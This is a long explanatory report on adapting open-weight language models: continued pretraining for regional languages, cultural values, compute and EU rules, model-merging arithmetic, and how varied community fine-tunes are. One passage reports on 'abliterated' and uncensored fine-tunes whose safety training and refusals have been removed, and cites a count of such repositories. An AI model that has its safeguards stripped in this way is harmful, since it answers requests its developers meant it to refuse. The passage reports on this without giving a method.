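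Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai also wanted the model to reason about Thai law, so they combined reinforcement learning with ordinary next-word training. After a day of training on four GPUs, both its legal reasoning and its knowledge of Thailand had improved. The method in effect adds a little continued pretraining to post-training, so the two stages are less distinct than their names suggest.

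Qwen3 Swallow offers a rare comparison of training stages within one project. Its developers continued pretraining Qwen3 8B on 200 billion tokens, then applied SFT and reinforcement learning, and tested the model after each stage. Scores on knowledge of Japan and on translation rose in the first stage and barely changed afterwards. The developers conclude that the model acquired this knowledge in continued pretraining. That is probably right for their recipe, but the later stages used general conversations, mathematics and science, so the comparison does not show what the model would have learned from SFT on Japanese history.

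SFT teaches a model an idiom or the name of a provincial festival only if the training text contains it, and a few thousand examples have room for very few such facts. Adapters are also limited by how few adjustable numbers they have. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), an early comparison with full training on programming and mathematics, found that adapters learned less new material but kept more of what the base model already knew. The gap in learning was especially clear in continued pretraining. The Thinking Machines experiments later showed the same limit on large datasets. An adapter is therefore a reasonable way to teach tone and format, but probably a poor way to train a model on 100 billion tokens of Thai.

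### Gains and losses in finished models

AI Singapore and the Swallow team have both changed their base models repeatedly. According to AI Singapore's list of models, its SEA-LION models moved to Llama 3 in their second version, to Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 in their third, and to Gemma 3, Qwen3 and the Swiss public model Apertus in their fourth. Version 4.5 uses Qwen3.6, according to the model card for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, and version 4.8 uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Swallow has gone from Llama 2 through Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 to Qwen3 and GPT-OSS in just over two years.

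Developers must repeat the training each time they change base models, though they can reuse their text collections and methods. After SEA-LION adopted Qwen3-32B in late 2025, the new model was trained on 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). *OpenSeal* (2026) gives a figure of about 500 billion for the Gemma 3 version.

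The table shows gains and losses in four finished models, each compared with its base or with the company's own assistant. All but the Armenian model also went through post-training. The scores come from the models' developers.

| Model | New tokens | Local gain | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120 billion parameters | 33.5 billion | Tamil average: 21.8 to 56.4 | Recognizing unsafe content in Indonesian: 55.2 to 49.3 |
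| GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | 400 billion | Knowledge of Japan: +11.4 points | Hard science questions in English: −8.6 points |
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 200 billion | Knowledge of Japan: +4.6 points | English average no better than Qwen3 8B |
| Armenian Gemma 4 | 10 billion | Reading comprehension: +9.7 points | Labelling parts of speech: 18% to 1% |

Losses have become easier to avoid, but they still occur. Llama 3.3 Swallow gained 16.2 points on questions about Japan but lost 14.0 on a Japanese programming test. The programming loss was more than 20 points in early trials, until the developers had a Llama model tidy up the code in the training data. GPT-OSS Swallow 120B had no comparable programming loss and gained 15 points on a mathematics competition, but its science score dropped, and its developers have not explained why.

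Average scores on tests of a region's languages can exaggerate what continued pretraining contributes. Scores on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, also depend on how well a model follows instructions. In the Llama version of SEA-LION v3, continued pretraining added 6.1 points to the SEA-HELM average. The first round of supervised fine-tuning, which was mostly in English, added 7.9, and the second added 8.7.

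### Whether values follow the language

Most of these tests measure language ability and knowledge. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to culture in six models built for India and six global ones. It compares values using the World Values Survey and 94 questions from Pew's international surveys on which Indians and Americans disagree. It also covers practices, with 46 factual questions about Indian customs and 29 short scenes about etiquette. In one scene, a guest starts eating with her left hand at a friend's home, and the model has to judge whether this is acceptable. The easiest version states the rule, while the hardest gives only the country, so the model has to know the norm already.

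The Indian models were no closer to Indian norms than the global ones. The average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of them, and some of the Indian models were further from Indian norms than the global model they were built on. Prompts meant to bring out Indian values hardly helped. The researchers also had 115 Indians write short texts, such as one about a favourite festival, with suggestions from an Indian or a global model. Suggestions from both kinds of model shifted their writing towards Westernized or exoticized descriptions.

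Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded text, particularly in pretraining. This is plausible, but comparing finished models cannot confirm it. The measure based on the World Values Survey also reduces each country to a single average, though the one based on Pew's questions uses the full spread of answers. A model that matched the Indian average perfectly could still miss most of what Indians disagree about, which is a serious gap if the aim is pluralism.

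Asking a model questions in a local language does not reliably bring out local values. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models, including some specialized in Arabic, on values in the Middle East and North Africa. Nearly all matched local values less well when questioned in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English. The drop was small, 0.05 points on the study's scale, and the models' weaker command of those languages could explain it. By contrast, *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites earlier research in which training on text in a culture's main language made models' answers fit that culture better.

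Both outcomes occurred in SEA-LION v4.8. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the score for Tamil language understanding rose from 19.4 to 75.3, while the score for Tamil culture fell from 10.2 to 3.3, on a scale where 0 is random guessing. The culture test requires reasoning about relationships between culturally specific things, so it goes somewhat beyond trivia but does not measure values. AI Singapore finished this model by merging it with another Nvidia model that scored 0 on Tamil culture, which may have caused some of the loss. In the 120-billion-parameter model, culture scores improved in all seven languages, and the Tamil score rose from 18.8 to 47.5.

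The larger model's Filipino culture score also rose, from 53.1 to 71.7, even though the continued pretraining included no dedicated Filipino text. The post-training data did include Filipino, so post-training may explain much of the gain, along with transfer from other languages. Part of the Filipino test, called KALAHI, uses situations that native speakers said they might plausibly face. The model now has to write a response to each situation instead of choosing one from a list, and another model grades it. This is closer to how people use a chatbot than a quiz about festivals is, but the score then depends on how well the grading model can judge answers about Filipino culture.

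These results suggest that continued pretraining teaches language and facts much more reliably than values. The best evidence that it fails on values comes from models with at most 24 billion parameters, many of them now old. The Swallow and Typhoon reports include no survey of values, so they don't show whether newer models do better.

### What it costs, and when EU law counts a new model

The computing cost is modest. For 100 billion tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule of six operations per parameter and token gives

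6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10²¹ operations

That is about 0.7% of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. Ng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on twice as many new tokens in about six days on 64 H100s, which would cost roughly $18,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. AI Singapore's 30-billion-parameter model activates only 3 billion parameters for each token, and training it on 150 billion tokens took about 3,700 hours on newer H200 chips.

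For small languages, text is scarcer than computing power. Arakelyan and colleagues' Armenian news collection, built from 15 years of crawling, has 3.3 billion tokens. The largest of the three web collections they compared it with has 5.8 billion, so a training run of 100 billion tokens would have to repeat it about 17 times. They cite research showing that repetition helps much less after about four passes. Translation can supply more text, as it did with the mathematics problems, but a model trained on translated text learns the language without the culture.

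The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) cover models, including those that generate language, that took more than 10²³ operations to train. Someone who significantly modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one, with a provider's legal duties. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes a modification is significant when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 8B, a third would be 2.4 × 10²³ operations, or 5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

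A fallback applies when the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. For ordinary general-purpose models, the threshold is then a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 Swallow comes out above that:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) = 3.8 × 10²² operations

The ordinary rule applies because Alibaba has disclosed that it trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. The Swallow team used only about 0.6% of the original compute. If Alibaba had not published its figures and nobody could estimate them, the same work would have exceeded the threshold. A company that publishes less about its base model can therefore create legal duties for people who build on it, at least if they offer their models in the EU.

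Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model's outlook has changed. Training on a few hundred political examples can shift a model's answers on many subjects while using a negligible fraction of the threshold compute, whereas training on 200 billion tokens of Japanese web text may leave its politics mostly unchanged.

### What training from scratch adds

AI Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION from scratch instead of adapting a corporate base model. It did so because it wanted to spare users any copyright risk and because Meta had not disclosed Llama 2's training data, according to Computer Weekly. Southeast Asian content made up 13% of SEA-LION's training data, compared with 0.5% of Llama 2's.

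Continued pretraining cannot easily match that proportion. The third version was trained on 200 billion new tokens, including about 110 billion in Southeast Asian languages. Those 110 billion make up only 0.7% of the total when combined with the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta had already used. The forgetting experiments show that recent text influences a model more than its share suggests, but most of what the model has learned still comes from a collection that AI Singapore did not choose and cannot inspect.

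A model trained from scratch can score lower on local tests than one adapted from an existing base model. In the Swallow team's comparison, Llama 3.3 Swallow averaged higher on Japanese tasks than Sarashina2-70B, a Japanese model of the same size trained from scratch. AI Singapore stopped training from scratch after one version. For a government that mainly wants a useful assistant in its own language, continued pretraining is usually the better choice.

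The case for training from scratch is stronger when a country wants to decide what goes into the model. Training from scratch is the only way it can design the tokenizer for its own languages, exclude text with doubtful rights from the start, and choose the filters, which can affect the model's values. *Cultural (In)Competence* reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V2 removed pretraining text that reflected specifically American views, and that the model then did worse on tests of alignment with American norms.

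Apertus's developers released its training data and methods along with its weights, so outsiders can look for the source of a bias in the training text. Other countries can build on this work without repeating it, and AI Singapore has already fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus for SEA-LION. SEA-LION's developers still inherit other people's choices about the training text, but they can find out what those choices were.

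## What merging models can and cannot add

Continued pretraining takes days on dozens of data-centre chips, while merging models that others have already trained takes almost no computing. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models needs one addition and one multiplication per weight, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations. The hobby fine-tune on 50 million tokens needed 2.4 × 10¹⁸, about 150 million times as many. An ordinary computer without a GPU can do the averaging, and it spends most of the time reading and writing files.

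Merging also needs no training data. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* that free toolkits let people with little expertise merge models. The result is usually the same size as each parent, so it takes no more compute to run, and other hobbyists can merge it again. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, list 143 models of the Qwen2.5-7B family from a public leaderboard, and 81 of them are merges. That share is probably higher than among derivatives in general, because merging is an easy way to try for a better leaderboard score.

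### How the methods treat disagreement

Most merging methods work with task vectors. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning made to a base model's weights:

τ = θ_finetuned − θ_base

θ stands for all of a model's weights, so τ contains one number per weight. The chat vector that restores assistant skills after continued pretraining is also a task vector.

Suppose that a certain weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in one fine-tune and 0.46 in another. The entries in the two task vectors are +0.06 and −0.04, so the fine-tunes moved this weight in opposite directions. Plain averaging takes the midpoint:

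(0.56 + 0.46) / 2 = 0.51

Most of the two changes cancel out. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the base, usually after multiplying each by a chosen coefficient. With coefficients of 1, the result is

0.50 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.52

The changes also partly cancel in task arithmetic, but where a weight changed in the same direction in both parent models, the method adds the full changes. A negative coefficient subtracts a trait.

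TIES tries to avoid the cancelling. It first sets the smallest changes to zero, often 80% to 90% of them. For each weight it then adds up the remaining changes to see whether the total is positive or negative, discards the changes with the other sign, and averages the rest. In the example the total is +0.02, so TIES discards the −0.04 and keeps the +0.06:

0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56

The second parent has no influence on this weight, although it may prevail at others. (The formula in Hitit, Girrbach and Akata's *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) divides by the number of all parents rather than only those that agree, which gives 0.53.)

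DARE, short for "drop and rescale", deletes a random share p of each task vector and divides the rest by 1 − p. If p is one half, +0.06 becomes either 0 or +0.12, and −0.04 becomes either 0 or −0.08. Adding the results to the base gives 0.42, 0.50, 0.54 or 0.62, each equally likely. The average is 0.52, the same as for task arithmetic. DARE makes disagreements rarer, because both parents' changes survive at only a quarter of the weights, but it doesn't settle them. Hobbyists often combine it with TIES.

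Spherical interpolation (SLERP) merges two models at a time. It treats each model's weights as a long arrow and moves along the arc between the two arrows instead of the straight line:

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω) × θ₁ + sin(tΩ) × θ₂] / sin Ω

Ω is the angle between the arrows, and t sets how far to go from the first to the second. The result for one weight depends on all the others. But two fine-tunes of the same base usually differ so little that the arc is almost straight, and SLERP would give about 0.51 here.

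None of these calculations accounts for what a weight does in the model. A single weight does not correspond to a single opinion, so we cannot predict from the arithmetic which parent's view of immigration the merged model will express.

### Why parents need a common ancestor

Standard merging combines each weight in one model with the weight at the same position in the other, so the models must have the same architecture. In practice they must also come from the same base, because a network can store the same skill in many different arrangements. For example, swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves a model's answers unchanged. Two separately trained models will almost certainly have their neurons arranged differently, so averaging them mixes unrelated weights.

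Fine-tuning normally preserves the base model's internal arrangement. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) explain that two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model have weights close enough that weighted averages of them also work well. This does not hold for models trained separately from scratch.

Merging ties a community of hobbyists more closely to one company's base. Someone who fine-tunes a popular Qwen model can merge it with many others, while someone who starts from a rarely used base such as Olmo or Apertus has few models to merge with. Switching bases is also difficult, because a team cannot simply add its old task vectors to a model from another family.

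Evolutionary merging, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in 2024, automates the search for a merge recipe by trying many combinations, keeping the best and varying them further. This finds better merges than guesswork. It does not by itself make unrelated weights compatible, though some methods can work around the need for a shared base model. Sakana's best-known example, a Japanese model with mathematical skills, combined three fine-tunes of Mistral 7B.

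Layer stacking, or "frankenmerging", builds a deeper model by stacking layers from several models. The source models can differ in depth, but each layer has to work with the activations it receives from the layer below, so closely related models are the safest choice. There is little systematic evidence on how well the merged models perform.

Other methods try to rearrange one model's neurons to match another's before averaging. Rame and colleagues called the results moderate in 2023. Researchers have since proposed newer versions, but Hitit and colleagues confined their large test to models with a common base. Another method, FuseChat, uses training to transfer knowledge between models with different architectures before merging. Moving a trait from a Llama model to a Qwen model therefore still generally requires training, such as distillation.

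### Small gains and lost specialities

Merging random public fine-tunes can bring small improvements. Hitit and colleagues took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, collected twelve public fine-tunes of each, and merged various selections. On 16 general benchmarks, only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base. Task arithmetic, which in this study effectively averaged the task vectors, beat the base in every selection of six or more fine-tunes. With all twelve, the average gain was about one percentage point. TIES gained less, and two newer methods made the models worse.

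The geometry of averaging helps explain why the changes are so small. If n task vectors have the same length L and point in unrelated directions, their average has length

L / √n

A merge of twelve fine-tunes is about 0.29 times as far from the company's base model as each of its parents is. Its stances may also move back towards those of the base, although the benchmarks measured only abilities.

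Merging harms specialized skills more. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained specialists for eight language tasks and merged the eight that shared each base model. Most merging methods typically lost 10% to 25% of the specialists' accuracy, and DARE often lost far more. Averaging the Qwen2.5-7B specialists cut accuracy from 88.0% to 63.2% at recognizing duplicate questions, but only from 96.0% to 94.5% at judging the sentiment of film reviews.

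The choice of tasks to combine mattered much more than the merging method. Differences in the models' internal activations predicted failure well, but conflicting signs in their weights hardly predicted it. That weakens the case for TIES, which resolves these conflicts. *Souper-Model* (2025) likewise reports that simple averaging of well-chosen candidates was more reliable than TIES or DARE, both of which badly damaged the merged models' ability to use software tools.

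Together, these results suggest that a merge can gain a little general ability while losing much of what made its parents distinctive. Even the gains may be overstated. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), many shrink or disappear when a test requires the merged model to use several parents' abilities at once.

### Merging close relatives

Hobbyists often merge models that are themselves merges, so the parents become more alike. Hu and colleagues call this similarity model kinship and measure it as the correlation between two models' task vectors. They define the gain from a merge as the merged model's average benchmark score minus the average of its parents' scores. Among public merges based on Mistral 7B, higher kinship was associated with smaller changes in performance. Kinship predicted the size of a change better than its direction.

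They also merged three Mistral 7B fine-tunes over several generations. The best of the three scored 66.28, and they were almost unrelated, with kinship between −0.02 and 0.05. When the researchers kept merging the highest scorers, the top score reached 68.72 in the second generation and then stopped rising, with kinship among the top models mostly above 0.9. In a second run, they also merged the best model with the one least similar to it, and the top score reached 69.13 by the fifth generation.

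The comparison with inbreeding is reasonable, but the evidence for it is modest. The second strategy's advantage was only 0.41 points, and the largest gain in either run, 2.16 points, came from a pair with a kinship of 0.93. High kinship therefore suggests that a merge may gain little, but it doesn't rule out a large gain. Merging nearly identical parents does add little variety, because the result cannot differ much from either parent.

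Tamura and colleagues tested how well a model's family predicts its performance. They compared several ways of predicting scores on six benchmarks, using 2,934 models from the leaderboard. Predictions based on general features such as size and architecture had a correlation of 0.256 with the real scores. Averaging the results of a model's recorded relatives raised this to 0.523, and combining family ties with patterns in past results raised it to 0.579.

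Within the Qwen2.5-7B family, the scores of related models predicted a model's specialist scientific knowledge better (a correlation of 0.433) than its ability to follow instructions (0.175). This fits the evidence that fine-tuning changes how a model answers more easily than what it knows. A family tree is therefore useful for estimating an untested model's abilities, but the study did not examine political or moral stances.

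### Merging different preferences

Merging works fairly well when a single answer can satisfy both parents' preferences. Rame and colleagues trained two copies of an instruction-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarize news. One copy's reward measured completeness and the other's factual accuracy. They then merged the two:

θ = λ × θ₁ + (1 − λ) × θ₂

Varying λ from 0 to 1 produced models with different trade-offs between the two rewards. The merged models scored higher than averaging the parents' scores would predict, and nearly as well as models trained directly on a mixture of the two rewards. Direct training needs a new run for every mixture, whereas a user who has both parent models can choose λ freely.

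In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing real disagreement. They trained models for six preferences in three opposed pairs: answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, brief or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. But each merge combined only one preference from each pair. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merges did best of six methods, winning 55% of comparisons on average. Human judges preferred a single model trained on all eight combinations, which won 59% of its comparisons, while the merges won 55% of theirs.

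Merging more traits into a model makes each one harder to control. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, made task vectors for high and low levels of five personality traits. When they added one vector to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the trait rose steadily with the coefficient, with a correlation above 0.9. When they merged five vectors, one for each trait, the average correlation fell to between 0.58 and 0.65, though the narrower range of coefficients may explain some of the drop. Describing the desired personality in the prompt worked better on the same questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.83, but not on a measure of word choice. The researchers never merged the high and low versions of the same trait.

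A merge can also improve one value at the expense of another. In *MAPES* (2026), Kim and Lee trained adapters for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. Plain averaging raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on an honesty test from 49.2 to 67.2 but lowered its instruction-following score from 39.7 to 34.9. Instruction-following scores also fell in two of the other three models. They got better overall results by merging more selectively and then doing further preference training. Ordinary DPO accounted for most of the recovery after merging.

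On about 71% of the base model's weights, the four values would not all push in the same direction. Four random directions would disagree on 87.5% of the weights, so these values are more compatible than would be expected by chance. Opposed political positions might be much less compatible.

Some methods make merging easier by removing disagreement from the data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, score every preference pair by how consistently the better answer wins on all the values:

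VC = (g₁ + g₂) / (√2 × √(g₁² + g₂²))

Here g₁ and g₂ are the better answer's leads on two values. Leads of 1 and 0.2 give a score of 0.83, while a lead of 1 and a deficit of 0.8 give 0.11. With a strict threshold of 0.71, the method keeps the first pair and drops the second. This filtering is sensible for an assistant that should be both helpful and harmless, but it removes the pairs that show how to act when values conflict. *Bone Soups* (2025) instead trains each parent model on a mixture of rewards before merging, because merging models trained on single rewards does not reliably give the best compromise.

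### Merging opposed views

No published experiment seems to have merged models that take opposite sides on a political or cultural question. If two task vectors were exact opposites, averaging them would produce the base model again, with whatever stance the company had left in it. Real task vectors are unlikely to be exact opposites, and a model's answers do not change in proportion to the change in its weights.

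The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' test of how fragile a reversed party preference is. Halving the weight changes from the second stage of training, as they did, is the same as averaging the models from before and after that stage:

θ₁ + ½ × (θ₂ − θ₁) = ½ × θ₁ + ½ × θ₂

The averaged model reversed more than half of the Democratic answers that a Republican-leaning model had learned in the second stage of training, so it gave one parent's answer on some questions and the other's on the rest. A user who asked about a single issue would have got one party's answer, with no sign that the other parent's answer was different. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and such a model might describe both positions in open conversation. The two parents were also successive stages of one training run, not independent fine-tunes.

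Opposed views are therefore more likely to survive if people keep the parent models separate. Research on languages supports this. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that merged language adapters scored close to zero, while switching between separate adapters preserved performance in each language. *Family Matters* (2025) reports that merged language models can still be a good starting point for more training, but the main attraction of merging is avoiding that training. According to *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), training one adapter on data from many cultures can also blur the differences between some of them, though it can help with others, such as Korean and Bengali.

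A hundred small adapters, each storing a different viewpoint, can take up less space than one full copy of the model. The program that runs the model then has to load the right adapter for each user. Many hobbyists merge their adapters into the weights before uploading, but anyone who knows the exact base model can subtract its weights and recover the change.

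## How much viewpoint variety the fine-tunes contain

Fine-tuning can push a model to either side of a political question for a few dollars, so the derivatives on Hugging Face could in principle express a very wide range of viewpoints. The actual range depends on what people fine-tune models for and how much the resulting models' answers differ.

### What people make fine-tunes for

Nobody seems to have published a general count of fine-tunes by purpose, so the share meant to differ in viewpoint is unknown. A count would be hard to make because many models have no model card. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than half of the models on Hugging Face lack one, while Laufer and colleagues found that a third did.

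In their merging study, Hitit and colleagues list 24 public fine-tunes of two Llama instruct models. Judging by their names, most are for a task or a language, such as mathematics, Italian, running a smart home or evaluating offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. Two are "abliterated", meaning someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse. One, Dobby-Mini-Unhinged, seems meant to have a personality. None of the names suggests a political or religious outlook, but a model could have one that its name doesn't reflect, and the researchers were not trying to draw a random sample.

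Removing refusals is the only fine-tuning purpose for which there is a substantial count. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, crawled the pages of 15 prolific producers and used GPT-5 to classify the 17,727 repositories they found. Of these, 12,360 related to removing safety training. Only 3,471 of those held original models, about 0.1% of the models on the site, while 8,164 held compressed copies. A keyword search misses models that aren't labeled as uncensored, so the true number is probably higher. But a model that answers every question doesn't necessarily take an unusual position on any of them.

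Role-play seems to be another large category, since *State of AI* (2026) finds that role-play and programming dominate traffic on OpenRouter. A good role-play model can speak as a bishop or a revolutionary, but that ability is little evidence of how it answers a direct question about taxes.

### Fine-tunes with a declared outlook

Some hobbyists set out to change a model's outlook. One example is *Ostrich 27B*, a fine-tune of Qwen whose makers believe that AI models omit or underrepresent "wisdom that liberates". They trained it on subjects such as medicinal herbs, fasting, faith, bitcoin and preparedness, then merged two of their earlier models. They report an average score of 71% on the AHA 2026 test. One would need the original Qwen model's score on the same questions to tell how much of that comes from the training.

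Researchers have tested deliberate slants more thoroughly. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* describes RightWingGPT, LeftWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT, all fine-tuned from GPT-3.5. LeftWingGPT was trained on 34,434 passages from left-leaning magazines and authors, including *The Atlantic* and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. DepolarizingGPT was trained on the publications of a think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution, and a related book. GPT-3.5's weights are not public, so other people could not download or adapt any of the three models.

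*PoliTune* used open-weight models and checked their politics during training by repeatedly giving them questions from the Political Compass quiz. It also asked them to describe their political ideology and had GPT-4 score the answers. This second check is rather easy to pass, because a model can learn to call itself conservative without changing what it writes about topics such as pensions.

*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on several positions along the political spectrum, rather than just left and right. Fine-tuning made the models better at distinguishing neighbouring positions, most clearly on economic questions. On two of the political tests, the models had barely distinguished between ideologies before fine-tuning.

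A shift on such a test is only moderate evidence of a new outlook. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning and prompt wording both significantly affected scores on the quiz's 62 questions, and that fine-tuning sometimes moved the scores in unexpected directions. Fine-tuners can clearly build models with a distinct outlook, but these examples don't show how common such models are.

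### Measuring variety between and within bases

One way to measure the variety in a catalogue is to give every model the same contested questions and score its stance on each, for example from 0 for full opposition to 1 for full support. Statisticians then split the total variation into a part between groups and a part within them. With the base model as the group, the share that lies between bases is

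η² = SS_between / SS_total

SS stands for "sum of squares". SS_total is the sum of the squared differences between each model's score and the overall average. SS_between is the same sum, but with each model's score replaced by the average score of all the models that share its base.

As an invented example, take three bases whose fine-tunes average 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on some question. Each base has four fine-tunes, two of them 0.1 above its average and two 0.1 below. The overall average is 0.5, so

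SS_between = 4 × [(−0.2)² + 0² + 0.2²] = 0.32

SS_within = 12 × 0.1² = 0.12

η² = 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the variation is between the base models. If two of the three companies stopped releasing models and all fine-tuners moved to the third, most of the variety on this question would probably disappear.

A low η² means that fine-tuners produce most of the variation themselves, but the total variation may still be small. Suppose the three averages were 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, with fine-tunes 0.02 above and below. Then η² falls to 0.14, but all twelve models score between 0.47 and 0.53, so users would find nearly the same stance in each. Reports of η² should therefore include the total spread. The standard deviation is 0.19 in the first example and 0.02 in the second.

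With only a few models, η² can also be well above zero by chance. If someone assigned twelve models to three groups at random, η² would average 2/11, or 0.18, so the 0.14 in the second example is not evidence that the base has any influence. Random variation in answers increases the variation within groups, which makes the bases look less important than they are. Each question also needs its own calculation, because averaging across questions would make a model that strongly supports one policy and strongly opposes another look neutral on both.

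No one seems to have published an η² for the political or moral stances of community fine-tunes. In the nearest result, Itzhak and colleagues found that models' cognitive biases group more clearly by base model than by instruction data. Most research on similarity between models instead compares finished models from different companies.

### Different models, similar answers

The best-known study of this kind, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers on similar subjects got similar numbers. On this measure, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o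 and 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also used some identical phrases when advertising a phone case.

Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison is too easy. Two metaphors about time that express different ideas will still resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. They therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower averages that Jiang and colleagues found between models. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers alike.

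This objection accounts for only part of the effect, because pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the study's most famous example by asking 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. The models compared time to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. The other metaphors varied more than the original description of two clusters suggests, and time was one of the least diverse of twelve topics.

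Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 separate measures. They sampled at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 requests and calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between two answers from the same model, D_inter the distance between answers from different models to the same request, and D_random the distance between randomly paired answers. N is 1 if switching models makes no more difference than asking the same model again, and 0 if answers from different models are as far apart as random pairs. For the embedding measure,

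N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91

N was 0.81 for a measure that matches individual sentences by content, but much lower for features of form, such as exact wording (0.34) and standard opening phrases (0.12). Qiu and colleagues summarize this as models producing similar content in different words.

The trend over time also depends on the measure. Between the 2024 and 2026 releases, different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, but they became more alike in overall meaning. Users may therefore notice that chatbots increasingly differ in style while their ideas remain close. However, the embedding measure used to compare overall meaning is a weak guide to viewpoints. It correlated only moderately (0.42) with human ratings of how similar two answers were in meaning, and it could easily score an essay for a carbon tax as very similar to an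 essay against it.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) finds that answers from different model families resemble each other more than human answers do in almost every language it tests. The OLMo 2 and Mistral families gave the most varied answers, while Qwen's were notably uniform in Chinese. Some of the apparent variety in other languages arose because small models sometimes wrote incoherent text, which lowers the similarity score.

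### Whether community tuning widens the range

Most of the models in these studies come straight from companies. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) also included some persona-tuned and community-tuned models, among them Hermes and MythoMax. Parikh asked 105 models 96 questions such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and accepted only one-word answers, so the comparison needed no embeddings or judge. Across all models, "oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools.

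Each answer gets a score in bits:

score = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match it)

The full formula adds a small correction to keep the score finite when no other model gives the same answer. An answer that half of the other models give scores 1 bit, and an answer that an eighth of them give scores 3 bits. The six persona-tuned and community-tuned models averaged 2.50 bits, compared with 1.54 for models from the leading American labs and 1.59 for those from Chinese labs. A one-bit difference means an answer is, on average, half as common among the other models.

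This is the most direct evidence that community tuning widens the range of answers, but it covers only six models, and much of the difference came from random sampling. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, so that each model always produced its most probable token, WizardLM-2 dropped from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of all 105 models. Hermes 4 70B fell by 1.85 bits, but it still ranked second when Parikh compared only each model's most frequent answers, so some of its difference persisted. Someone who asks an unusual model a question only once may therefore get the same answer most models give, especially in an app with a low temperature.

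The range also depends on which instruct model a fine-tuner starts from. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports how many answers with different meanings several models gave when asked each of 200 questions ten times. The pretrained Qwen3-14B base averaged 9.3 per question, and Alibaba's instruct version averaged 3.6. The instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B averaged 7.9 and 7.3. These instruct models differ in size, so training may not explain the whole gap between them. Still, a hobbyist who wants varied answers should probably test an instruct model before building on it, or start from a pretrained base.

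Models from the same family also share some unusual answers. For 56 of the 93 models in Parikh's census with at least one relative, the most similar other model was a relative. The models' general tendency to avoid common answers, together with the rarity of the answers they choose instead, would produce about 43 such matches. Family membership therefore has a measurable effect, but a modest one compared with the agreement across the whole field.

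### Shared mistakes

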